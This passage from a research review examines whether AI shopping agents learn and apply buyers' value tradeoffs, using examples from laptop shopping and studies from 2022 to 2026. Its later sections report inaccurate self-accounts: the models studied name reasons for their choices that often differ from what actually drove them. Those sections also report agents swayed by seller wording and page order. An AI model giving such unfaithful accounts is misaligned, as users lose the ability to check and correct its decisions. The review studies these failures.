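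The agents also asked few questions. Each shopping scenario had about five preferences, but Claude sent the shopper only 2.2 messages on average. More questions would have revealed more of the hard preferences, but a general question such as "Is there anything else you'd like?" can't reveal a triggered one, because the agent has to mention the relevant feature first.

Soft preferences come closest to value tradeoffs, since the 4 points out of 10 measure how much the shopper minds. But the simulated shopper never reveals this number. If the agent has trouble finding a match, the shopper will say they are flexible, but not how flexible. An agent that asked the analyst's question, "How much more would you pay for this?", wouldn't get a usable answer.

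### An hour of questions about the person

Longer interviews don't necessarily help. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The model asked ten open questions about different areas of psychology, then three to five more based on the answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas in which values or obligations conflicted, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

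GPT-5 was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the tailored questions were no more useful than the fixed ones. However, the tailored questions raised GPT-5's success rate at guessing people's types on the Myers-Briggs personality test from 33% to 54%.

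To find out why, the researchers used another model to examine 453 of the wrong predictions. It labeled 85% of them as having nothing in the transcript that favored the person's actual answer over the alternatives. For example, someone might say they value loyalty without indicating what they would do if loyalty to a friend conflicted with a promise to an employer. Only 9 of 782 person-question pairs came with an explicit statement about that kind of situation. No human checked these labels, but a model from a different company produced mostly the same ones.

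The study covered moral dilemmas, not purchases, and its questions were about people's lives in general, so an hour of questions about laptops might still be useful. In Li and colleagues' experiment, five minutes of questions about stealing bread improved predictions on that subject. Questions probably need to resemble the decision. Knowing that the translator is careful with money doesn't reveal whether he would pay $48 for an hour of battery life. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that force a tradeoff, along with questions about what people have actually done. Decision analysts have long asked people to make specific tradeoffs, though usually hypothetical ones.

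### Compared with a professional interview

Language models have asked questions that resemble some steps of an analyst's interview, but they have skipped others.

| Step | What the analyst asks the translator | Closest question from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What do you want from a laptop? | Much the same |
| Ranges | What are the worst and best levels you would consider? | What is your budget? |
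| Independence | Are four more hours still worth $192 if both laptops weigh 2.2 kg? | None |
| Indifference | What price would make a 6-hour laptop as good as a 16-hour one at $1,500? | What is this set of goods worth to you? |
| Consistency | Would you really pay $48 for another hour? | Is this a hard requirement or just a strong preference? |

Models are probably most useful for listing objectives, the first step, because people forget so many of their own. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert had GPT-4o mini list objectives for six organizational and policy decisions and compared its lists with ones published by decision analysts. Most objectives were reasonable individually, but the lists as a whole were poor. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median score was 6.25 for being understandable but 2.75 for being complete and 2 for being concise. Detailed instructions about what makes a good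 list hardly helped. Keeney reviewed two of the lists, both for evacuating large buildings, and thought they were better than most individuals could create but not fit for a careful analysis.

Many items on the lists were means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. In a laptop interview, an efficient processor would be a means objective because it mainly gives the translator longer battery life, which is already on his list. Stronger models may list fewer of these. Bond and colleagues found that naming categories of objectives helped people more than showing them sample objectives, so a model might do better to ask "What about comfort?" before suggesting the keyboard.

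The closest work on indifference judgments concerns auctions in which people bid on combinations of goods. Huang, Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, built agents that ask a bidder what a combination is worth, or whether the bidder would prefer a different one at the current prices. The best design, which also began with an open question, reached nearly efficient outcomes with a fifth as many questions as an older method, though language models played the bidders in this study too. Answers to such questions imply tradeoffs. If the translator would pay up to $1,000 for an 8-hour laptop and $1,288 for an otherwise identical 14-hour one, he values the extra six hours at $288.

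In the CoShop conversations, a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the buyer had already said. For example, one buyer wanted a film with a mystery, an ensemble cast and a strong female lead, and GPT-5.2 asked how strict each requirement was. Saracay and colleagues regard such questions as wasted turns, which is true when the buyer has a fixed target. With a real buyer, they could be developed into useful questions about tradeoffs, but their current wording covers only importance and leaves out what the buyer would have to give up.

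Other researchers have used language models to run a formal procedure, but mostly a different one. *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI* (2024) describes instructions for GPT-4 to guide users through Saaty's pairwise comparisons, with the option of handing some steps to "virtual experts". According to *CritLens* (2026), most work of this kind automates the construction of the decision model, often by replacing the human experts. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) estimates tradeoffs from choices between pairs of options, but model agents playing hospital roles make the choices. Knowing how the options differed improved on predictions from their order alone in only two of six combinations of model and role.

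There seems to be no preprint in which a language model takes real people through the analyst's procedure, from setting ranges to checking consistency, though a medical or management journal may have published such a study. So nobody seems to have shown that a model gets better tradeoffs from people than an analyst or a questionnaire does. Current models should find it easy to ask the questions and do the arithmetic. A harder problem is that people's answers may still depend on whether they adjust one option until it is as good as another or choose between the two. But a model could ask every buyer both ways with little extra effort and check whether the difference changes which laptop it recommends.

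## Language models that infer or supply the weights, 2022 to 2026

An agent can also try to work out a buyer's weights without asking. Suppose it knows only that the translator once bought laptop B when A and C were also on sale. He must value six more hours of battery life and 0.36 kg less mass at more than $320 in total, or he would have bought A. He must also value a further 0.54 kg reduction at less than $320 plus two hours of battery life, or he would have bought C. His choice rules out the surveyor's weights, but it is consistent with valuing an hour of battery life at either $48 or $80.

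An agent that knows nothing about a buyer can use the preferences of buyers in general. If half of them are like the translator and half like the surveyor, an agent with a perfect estimate of the average weights would recommend B to everyone. B is right for the translator, but the surveyor would have paid $340 to get C instead. So a model can estimate a population's average tradeoffs accurately without knowing those of the person it is shopping for, and we can't learn much about one ability from studies of the other.

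### Learning from five flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models infer an individual's preferences. It used a simplified version of the flight-booking game from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). In each round, a simulated user sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and picks the one with the highest score.

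The score is a weighted sum of the four features. Each hidden weight is −1, −½, 0, ½ or 1, so a user can strongly or weakly prefer high or low levels of a feature, or not care about it. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, of which the researchers used 624, presumably leaving out the one where every weight is zero. In each of five rounds, the language model recommends one of three new flights and is then told which one the user picked. The researchers then test it on 100 new sets of three flights for the same user, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

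One choice can have several explanations. In one example, the user can pay $100 for a ten-hour trip with two stops, $370 for seven hours with one stop, or $750 for a nonstop flight of under four and a half hours. A user who takes the nonstop flight might dislike stops, dislike long flights, or, in this game, like high prices.

Qiu and colleagues wrote a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, to find out how much anyone could learn from such choices. This "Bayesian assistant" starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely, and after each round it drops those who would have picked a different flight. Because the score is a sum, the program can find the flight with the highest expected score using only the average of each weight across the remaining users. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

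Language models learned much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% after one round to 51% after five, and GPT-4.1 mini from 40% to 42%. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%. Running thirty rounds instead of five didn't meaningfully improve the models' results, and neither did telling them to reason step by step.

The researchers then trained three small open models on example conversations. One version of each model learned from the users' true choices, and another learned from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

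| Model | No extra training | True choices | Bayesian assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training a model on a Bayesian assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training it on users' true choices. Two users may both pick the nonstop flight, one to avoid stops and the other to save time. Their next choices may differ, although nothing the model has seen distinguishes the two users. When they do, training on true choices pushes the model to give different answers to the same evidence. The Bayesian assistant makes the same best guess for both users, which a model can learn to reproduce.

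The training also helped with products it hadn't covered. The Gemma model that learned from the Bayesian assistant was trained only on flights, but it improved from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real product descriptions.

With 500 human users, the original models did well from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Qiu and colleagues think this is because people's preferences are fairly predictable. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, say that models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This works for most travelers but not for one whose employer is paying. The models that had learned from the Bayesian assistant did improve with each choice. They also did better than the assistant, apparently because they coped better with people whose choices didn't match their stated preferences.

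### Knowing the weights and using them

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied these models, mainly Gemma 2 9B, and measured how often each version recommended the same flight as the Bayesian assistant. The version that learned from the assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that learned from true choices. The original model agreed at close to the chance rate. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed, it usually favored the assistant's second choice over its third.

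They also used a simple statistical method to read estimates of the user's weights from the models' internal activity, then put these estimates into the exact formula to choose the flight. This raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained version, but from 69% to 78% for the version trained on true choices. That version's internal activity apparently contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected.

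Qiu and colleagues had found something similar without looking inside the models. They asked the models to rate the user's preferences, such as for price, on a scale from 1 to 5, and calculated recommendations from the ratings. This generally worked better than asking for a recommendation directly. An agent shopping for a laptop could likewise write down its estimate of the buyer's weights, which the buyer could then correct, and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software.

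### Evidence from newer models

All these models are old and most are small. There seem to be no published results on the flight task for current frontier models. The closest evidence comes from *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. The models received records of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. They had to estimate the probability of the outcome in a new case and, separately, choose an action given the loss from each kind of mistake.

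This design separates errors in a model's probability estimate from choices of action that don't fit that estimate. With reasoning on, the three models made no consequential errors of either kind when there was at most one feature. With more features, errors appeared, and Claude's and Gemini's came mostly from wrong probabilities. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 often chose an action that didn't fit its estimate, even in the simplest cases.

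Some of the wrong probabilities may have been reasonable. In the main test, only the number of features present affected the outcome, and the models had to infer this. Their losses were smaller when Sun and colleagues instead scored them by the outcomes for each combination of features.

These results concern facts about the world rather than a person's preferences, and the models had at least 50 past cases to learn from, whereas a shopping agent may have only two or three purchases. Even so, a model that can achieve these results should be able to do much better than 37% on the flight task if allowed to reason.

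### Learning from what people write

The way people ask for something also gives information about their weights. In Lin and colleagues' original game, one player received a set of weights for eight flight features and described the flight they wanted to a partner. If a player asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it is expensive, the airline probably matters to them, but they may still prefer cheap flights. A model that considered both the flight and the wording was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to identify the flight. But Lin and colleagues note that even players who tried to describe all their preferences left the tradeoffs between them unclear. A buyer's request for "long battery life, but not too expensive" is similarly unclear, because it fits both $48 and $80 per hour of battery life.

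In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, Songting Dong, a marketing researcher at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), studied emails in which customers explained how they would choose a car or a mobile phone. The emails averaged 1,213 words for cars and 626 for phones, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Understanding customer decision-making*. A language model with extra training on some of the responses captured 17.2% of the information in the car study, compared with 13.7% for the best older method of interpreting such emails. In the phone study, which involved fewer features, the model captured 30.6% in the first validation set.

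Given about 1,200 words from each customer, the model still missed most of the information, though part of what it missed may have been noise. The emails describe how individuals choose, but training on a quarter of the responses, which was enough for strong results, could also have taught the model what car buyers usually want. The figures don't show how much the model relied on knowledge of the individual and how much on knowledge of buyers in general.

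Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, compared written explanations with a simple formula for the same people. They asked 26 participants to choose between pairs of possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six attributes, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. A program chose the questions to narrow down each person's weights in an additive formula with linear scales. This took an average of about 40 questions per person, ranging from 17 to 74.

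Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen questions to test the formula. It predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those where the participant said the options were too close to call.

Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers asked three language models to predict the same test answers from these explanations and the participants' earlier answers.

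| Method | Accuracy for these 13 people |
|---|---|
| Additive formula | 82.3% |
| Language models with answers and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language models that also saw the fitted weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |

The 13 people gave 130 test answers. The formula got 107 right, and the best language model got 103 with the weights and 95 without them. A difference of four answers is too small to show that the formula is better than the best combination of model and weights, but the explanations don't seem to have contained much that the weights had missed. One of the models was GPT-6 Luna, but the other two were GPT-5.4 mini and a small Mistral model, so stronger models might do better. The program had also chosen its questions to suit the formula.

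This is a test of individual weights, which varied widely. The average weight on waiting-list survival was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The average weight on the transplant rate among patients who are hard to match for biological reasons was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The averages were therefore far from many participants' own weights.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights anyway, because a country needs a single policy for allocating hearts. In simulations with 2019 data, a policy optimized for the averaged weights achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, while the current US policy achieved 66%. People buying their own laptops don't need a shared policy, so there is no similar reason to average their weights.

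### What the average person wants

Language models may have learned a lot about average tradeoffs from their training. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other attributes. The researchers ran the model before publishing the human results, so it couldn't have learned them from the internet.

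GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. A model can do this without any information about the individuals if it picks the most popular option. Suppose 80% of buyers prefer laptop B to A. A model that always answers B will be right about those buyers and wrong about the other 20%. Predicting one buyer's choice from another's will be right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

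After removing random answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people's preferences split about 80 to 20 on average. GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first.

Each tradeoff is an attribute's effect on choices divided by the effect of income. The estimates from GPT-5.4's direct answers were about 45% higher than people's for longevity and about 31% lower for hardship at work, but these differences were within the margin of error. When the model reasoned first, its estimates were 127% higher than people's for longevity and 75% higher for hardship. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at estimating tradeoffs, so accurate predictions of choices don't guarantee a good estimate of what an attribute is worth.

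When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Researchers can average out this effect by randomizing the order, but an agent choosing a laptop may compare the options only once.

Abdel Haq and colleagues told the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in one version also the respondent's answers to eight questions about subjects such as money, work and risk. Neither version meaningfully improved the results. The researchers say their study can't establish whether models can reveal a specific individual's preferences.

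### A guess that choices can correct

A rough estimate of the average can still be a useful starting point. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) prompts a language model to estimate what a new user would probably pay for each improvement, and converts the estimates into coefficients for a logit model. If the price coefficient is −0.01 per dollar and the estimate for an hour of battery life is $30, the battery coefficient starts at 0.01 × 30 = 0.30 per hour. The program uses this number as the center of a bell curve and updates the curve by Bayes' rule after each choice. If the translator keeps paying $40 more for an extra hour, his estimated coefficient will rise toward its true value of 0.48.

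Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method, mostly with the fairly small open model Qwen3 32B, on seven sets of choices that people had made in surveys or on real trips. The table shows how often the method predicted choices correctly in three of these sets before it was given any by the same person.

| Starting information | Swiss intercity travel | London travel | US car purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
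| None | 26% | 22% | 34% |
| Language model, told only about the task | 56% | 47% | 57% |
| Language model, also told about the person | 63% | 62% | 52% |
| Survey of other people, plus facts about the person | 70% | 78% | 64% |

Most of the benefit came from the language model's knowledge of the task. Details such as age, income and the purpose of a trip improved accuracy in three of the seven datasets and slightly reduced it in the other four. The London data included whether people had a driving license and a car, which helps predict whether they will drive.

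The researchers also calculated how many people a company would have to survey to get a starting point as good as the language model's guess. On a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, it would need between about 6 and 40 people, depending on the dataset. On simple accuracy, it would need about 6 at most, except for beer, where it would need about 65. So a company that already has a few dozen customers' choices would gain little from the model's guess.

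Asking the language model how sure it was didn't help much. In tests on the Swiss data, the researchers had to make its stated ranges about 16 times wider before the program learned from new choices as fast as it did with a fixed wide range. They also gave the language model a person's earlier choices and had it predict the next ones itself. Its predictions were never significantly better than those made by updating the formula, and were up to 18 percentage points less accurate. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning, so a current model might do better.

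### Twins, criteria and hospital roles

Old reviews and forum posts might reveal more about a person than age and income do. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) used GPT-5.1 to create "digital twins" of 200 active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. Each twin could look up as many as 1,000 of the user's posts and comments.

Xuan and colleagues tested the twins on 163 occasions when a user had stated a preference between two levels of an attribute, such as a 1440p or a 4K screen. A twin had to predict the preference from earlier posts. The researchers report an accuracy of 87.73%, but also say that 149 of the 163 predictions were correct, which would be 91.4%.

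Both figures are well above chance, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing the more popular level, so it is hard to tell how much the twins knew about each user. The test also measures only which level a person prefers. Knowing that a user prefers 1440p because they think 4K is overrated doesn't show how much better the rest of a 4K monitor would have to be for them to choose it.

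The twins then took part in a conjoint study. Each twin chose one monitor from each of 16 pairs, and a single regression combined all 3,200 choices. Replacing an IPS panel with an OLED one added 0.774 to a monitor's score, and replacing a 27-inch screen with a 34-inch one added 0.484, so the better panel was worth 1.6 times as much as the larger screen. These tradeoffs are averages across the twins, and they can't be converted into dollars because price wasn't one of the attributes. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the twins' choices with those of the actual users, so the tradeoffs are untested. Their accuracy figure covers only individual preferences on one attribute at a time.

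In other studies, a model supplies weights that aren't meant to represent any particular person's preferences. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had models apply Saaty's whole procedure to legal questions, proposing their own criteria, weighting them and choosing an answer. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3% with the procedure, and to 81.7% when several cooperating agents divided the work. But two of the three open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, did worse when they followed the procedure in a single prompt or in steps.

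These legal questions have accepted answers, so weights can be judged by whether they lead to the right one. Nobody can check this way whether price should count twice as much as battery life for the translator. Han and colleagues' results show that the procedure can help some models reason, but not whether a model can recover anyone's preferences, individually or on average. Passing Saaty's consistency check wouldn't establish this either, because a model's comparisons can be perfectly consistent and still describe a different buyer.

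A language model can also play a stakeholder. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making*, agents with hospital roles choose between ways of running a simulated emergency department, each described by two outcomes. A logit model estimates how strongly each outcome affects their choices, and the ratio of the two coefficients gives the weight of one outcome relative to the other. The logit model includes a term for the order of the options because language models' judgments often depend on it. The researchers also check whether the outcomes predict choices better than the order alone does, since the ratio would otherwise mean little. Even a reliable ratio would only describe how a language model plays the role. Researchers would have to put the same choices to emergency department staff to find out whether the ratio matches the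 average staff member or any particular one.

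## Whether agents apply the tradeoffs they are given, 2025 to 2026

Suppose the translator gives a shopping agent the analyst's figures, which say that each extra hour of battery life is worth $48 to him and each 100-gram reduction in weight is worth about $27. The agent can then choose a laptop mostly by arithmetic. Laptop B runs six hours longer than A and is 360 grams lighter, which is worth $288 + $96 = $384 to him. A costs $780, so the agent should prefer B if it costs less than $1,164.

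To apply his tradeoffs faithfully, the agent has to use the same $48 for every pair of laptops, including one that went on sale this morning. It has to reach the same answer whichever page it opens first and however the seller words the description. Small differences should also have small effects, so adding $5 to B's price should change the choice only if B was less than $5 ahead. (If two laptops are identical except that one costs $5 less, the agent should still buy the cheaper one every time. Acting on a small difference is a mistake only when something more valuable points the other way.)

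### Choosing between two tabs

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested what influences an agent's choices. Their software, ABxLab, changes web pages before the agent sees them. In a simulated online shop, each agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the best product to the cart within ten actions. The agent saw the pages' text but no pictures.

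The researchers picked 50 pairs of similar products, with prices at most 50% apart and ratings at most ten percentage points apart. They added one of ten sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!", to the first page, the second page or neither, which made 1,500 versions of the task. They then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after editing the pages so that the prices were equal too. They ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each from the original pairs.

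The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a product ended up in the cart, for five of the models and for people.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Added sentence | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal | Seen first, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 | −4.1 |
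| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – | – |

In the original pairs, a higher rating added between 34 and 81 points for 14 of the 17 models, and a lower price had a significant effect on 13. The most effective sentence called the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. A two-for-one offer came next, followed by the best-seller claim.

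Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased, because these effects were often three to ten times as large as in people. But a larger effect doesn't necessarily show bias. Ratings would have a very large effect on a perfectly consistent shopper who cared about them, and a small effect on people who chose carelessly or for reasons the researchers didn't vary. Some of the sentences also contain useful information, since two for the price of one is a real discount and a recommendation from a review site is some evidence of quality.

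The order of the pages is not evidence about the products, so its effects are harder to defend. When ratings and prices were equal, order significantly affected 13 of the 17 models, all but GPT-5, o3 and the two Llama 4 models. Most of the 13 favored the page they saw second. Position also affected agents in ACES, another simulated shop. But an agent has to break ties somehow, and order significantly affected only four models in the original pairs, where ratings and prices usually differed. Order may therefore matter mostly in close decisions, where the wrong choice does the buyer little harm. GPT-4.1 Nano is different, since it chose the first product almost regardless of what was on the pages.

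### A dictionary rule or a weighted sum

Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents compare ratings first, then prices if the ratings are equal, and then the seller's claims if the prices are equal too. Decision theorists call this rule lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A lexicographic buyer who puts price first takes laptop A even if B costs $781. No amount of battery life makes up for the extra dollar, so this buyer has no value tradeoff between price and battery life.

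A weighted sum can make the effect of price jump when ratings are equal, so the jump alone doesn't show that an agent uses a hierarchy. For example, an agent that faithfully applies the translator's $48 an hour will pick a laptop that runs for 14 hours over an otherwise identical one that runs for 8, whether the first costs $50 more or $50 less. Price has no effect on that choice. If both laptops run for 14 hours, price alone determines the choice, and the agent always picks the cheaper one.

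A better test is whether choices respond to the size of the differences. With a weighted sum, a price advantage should matter more as it grows, until it outweighs everything else. In ABxLab, the chance of choosing the cheaper product rose once it was clearly cheaper and then changed little, and even a doubling of the price had only a modest effect. This looks more like a rule based on which product is cheaper than one based on how much cheaper it is. Alternatively, the agents may have taken a very low price as a sign of poor quality, which would partly cancel the saving.

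Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured a rate of exchange. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They tested six kinds of added sentence. With each kind, models chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $18 to $235 on a $1,100 laptop.

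One of the largest premiums came from wording alone. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. These are the same fact, so a faithful agent would pay nothing extra for the first product. The main model in this study was GPT-4o, an old model, but the method would work on any agent.

### User profiles that act as switches

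The agents in these experiments had no instructions about what the user wanted, so Cherep and colleagues also tested six of their models with a one-line profile of the user. One profile said that the user was on a tight budget, and its opposite said that the user would pay more for a better product. Other pairs described a user who did or didn't value high ratings, or who did or didn't trust expert recommendations. A final pair combined price and ratings.

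When the profile said that the user valued experts, the agents followed the added sentence almost every time and largely stopped responding to price and ratings. When it said that the user distrusted experts, the sentence's effect nearly disappeared and sometimes reversed. Profiles about price and ratings had much the same effect. Cherep and colleagues compare the profiles to switches because a stated preference dominated the decision, no matter what the user had to give up on other attributes.

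A weighted sum would respond more gradually to a tighter budget. Suppose the translator's price weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the weights for battery life and mass keep their ratio of 3 to 2. An hour of battery life is now worth $32 to him instead of $48, and B is worth $256 more than A instead of $384. At today's prices he should switch to A, because B costs $320 more. But if B went on sale for $1,000, he should buy B. An agent that considers only price when the budget is tight would buy A even if B cost $800, and the translator would lose $236 in value.

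However, the agents were told only that "the user is on a tight budget", which contains no amounts and is compatible with almost any choice. A human assistant who heard only that sentence might also buy the cheapest laptop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that users shouldn't describe their preferences to these agents in one line, but weaker evidence that the agents would ignore a figure such as $48 an hour.

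Broad descriptions also let agents count almost anything as a match. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), telling agents about a user's values changed what they bought. For example, they applied discounts for a frugal user. But they sometimes judged a product by loosely related features, such as treating a brand's durability as a sign of concern for the wider world. They also tended to stop searching once they found an item they could justify, so they could miss one the user would have preferred.

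### Tradeoffs stated as numbers

The closest test of numerical tradeoffs comes from medicine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models descriptions of patients. For each patient, the model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They used a logit model to infer how heavily each language model weighted a missed illness or a deferral relative to a false alarm.

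Next, the researchers told the models which tradeoffs to apply and estimated the tradeoffs again from the new decisions. The estimates usually moved toward the stated values, but some stopped well short, some went too far, and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort. The high-effort version was also the most likely of the four to land close to the target. For example, an agent choosing a laptop might at first act as if an hour of battery life were worth $100. After the user says it is worth $48, the agent's estimate might fall only to $75, fall too far to $30, or rise to $120.

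Models don't seem to have this trouble when the objective is completely explicit. In *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), which concerns taxation when AI agents make decisions for people, models from five families were told to maximize a given score, and they picked the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs. The medical task was harder because the models had to judge how likely the illness was and then combine that judgment with the costs.

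Writing down the intermediate number also made decisions more consistent in the medical task. When Yamin and colleagues put GPT-5's own probability estimate into the prompt, the high-effort version's decisions fitted a single set of tradeoffs in every case, up from 74.6%. But the tradeoffs changed, because the models became less likely to defer. An agent can therefore become more consistent without getting closer to what its user wants, so a buyer would need to check its consistency and its match to the user's preferences separately.

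### Whether a model can say what decided its choice

A buyer might try to check by asking the agent why it chose B. If the agent answers "because it's lighter" when it chose B for its battery life, the translator may correct the wrong tradeoff.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' explanations with their choices. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two software tools, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was best on all four. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted an additive formula to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others.

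The formula predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the models were weighing the attributes fairly consistently. Freedman and Toni identified the decisive attribute by multiplying each attribute's weight by the difference between the options and taking the largest contribution to the predicted choice. The model named that attribute only 61.0% of the time. That is better than chance, but a random guess among the attributes that favor the chosen option would be right at least a third of the time, since there are at most three of them.

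Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally to the model's choice. The researchers sorted the problems by the gap between the two largest contributions. The named and inferred attributes differed in 42% of problems in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11% in the quarter with the largest. If battery life and mass contribute almost equally to a choice, naming the wrong one does little harm. But when the named and inferred attributes differed, the formula was usually the better guide. In 314 such cases, removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, while removing the named one changed it 36% of the time.

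The experiment also tested whether the models gave the same answer when the options and attributes were reordered. Each problem had four versions with different orders, and each model answered each version three times. Any two of these twelve answers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. All the models were small, and the best known was GPT-5-mini.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper. The training data never mentioned the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models couldn't infer the weights from common sense.

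Plunkett and colleagues estimated the trained models' weights from new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models to report them. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not been trained on the choices. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half, which raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. This extra training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

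These results don't contradict Freedman and Toni's, since both studies found that models can report to some extent what drives their choices. But correlation is a lenient measure of tradeoffs here. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reports every sign correctly but gives every weight the same size has a correlation of 0.87. In laptop shopping, the sizes of the weights are harder to report than the signs, because nearly everyone wants a lower price, a longer battery life and a lighter laptop.

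The medical study by Yamin and colleagues tested amounts more directly, and the models did badly. The relative costs the models said they would use matched their actual decisions 24% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, while costs inferred from their choices matched 61% to 82% of the time. Training on correct reports might help here as well, but for now a buyer can learn more about an agent's tradeoffs from its past choices than from its explanation.

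### Writing a formula or picking directly

When an agent writes a formula and ordinary code does the scoring, neither the order of the options nor the words "best seller" affects the result. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with letting a language model pick.

Their first method, LISTEN-U, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's description of what they want and writes a weight for each attribute.
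2. Code rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, adds up the weighted scores and finds the best option.
3. The model reads the full details of that option, including any text that the formula ignores, and revises the weights.
4. The code scores everything again, and the cycle repeats.

The second method, LISTEN-T, is a tournament. The model sees random batches of up to 32 options, picks a winner from each, then picks the overall winner from the batch winners.

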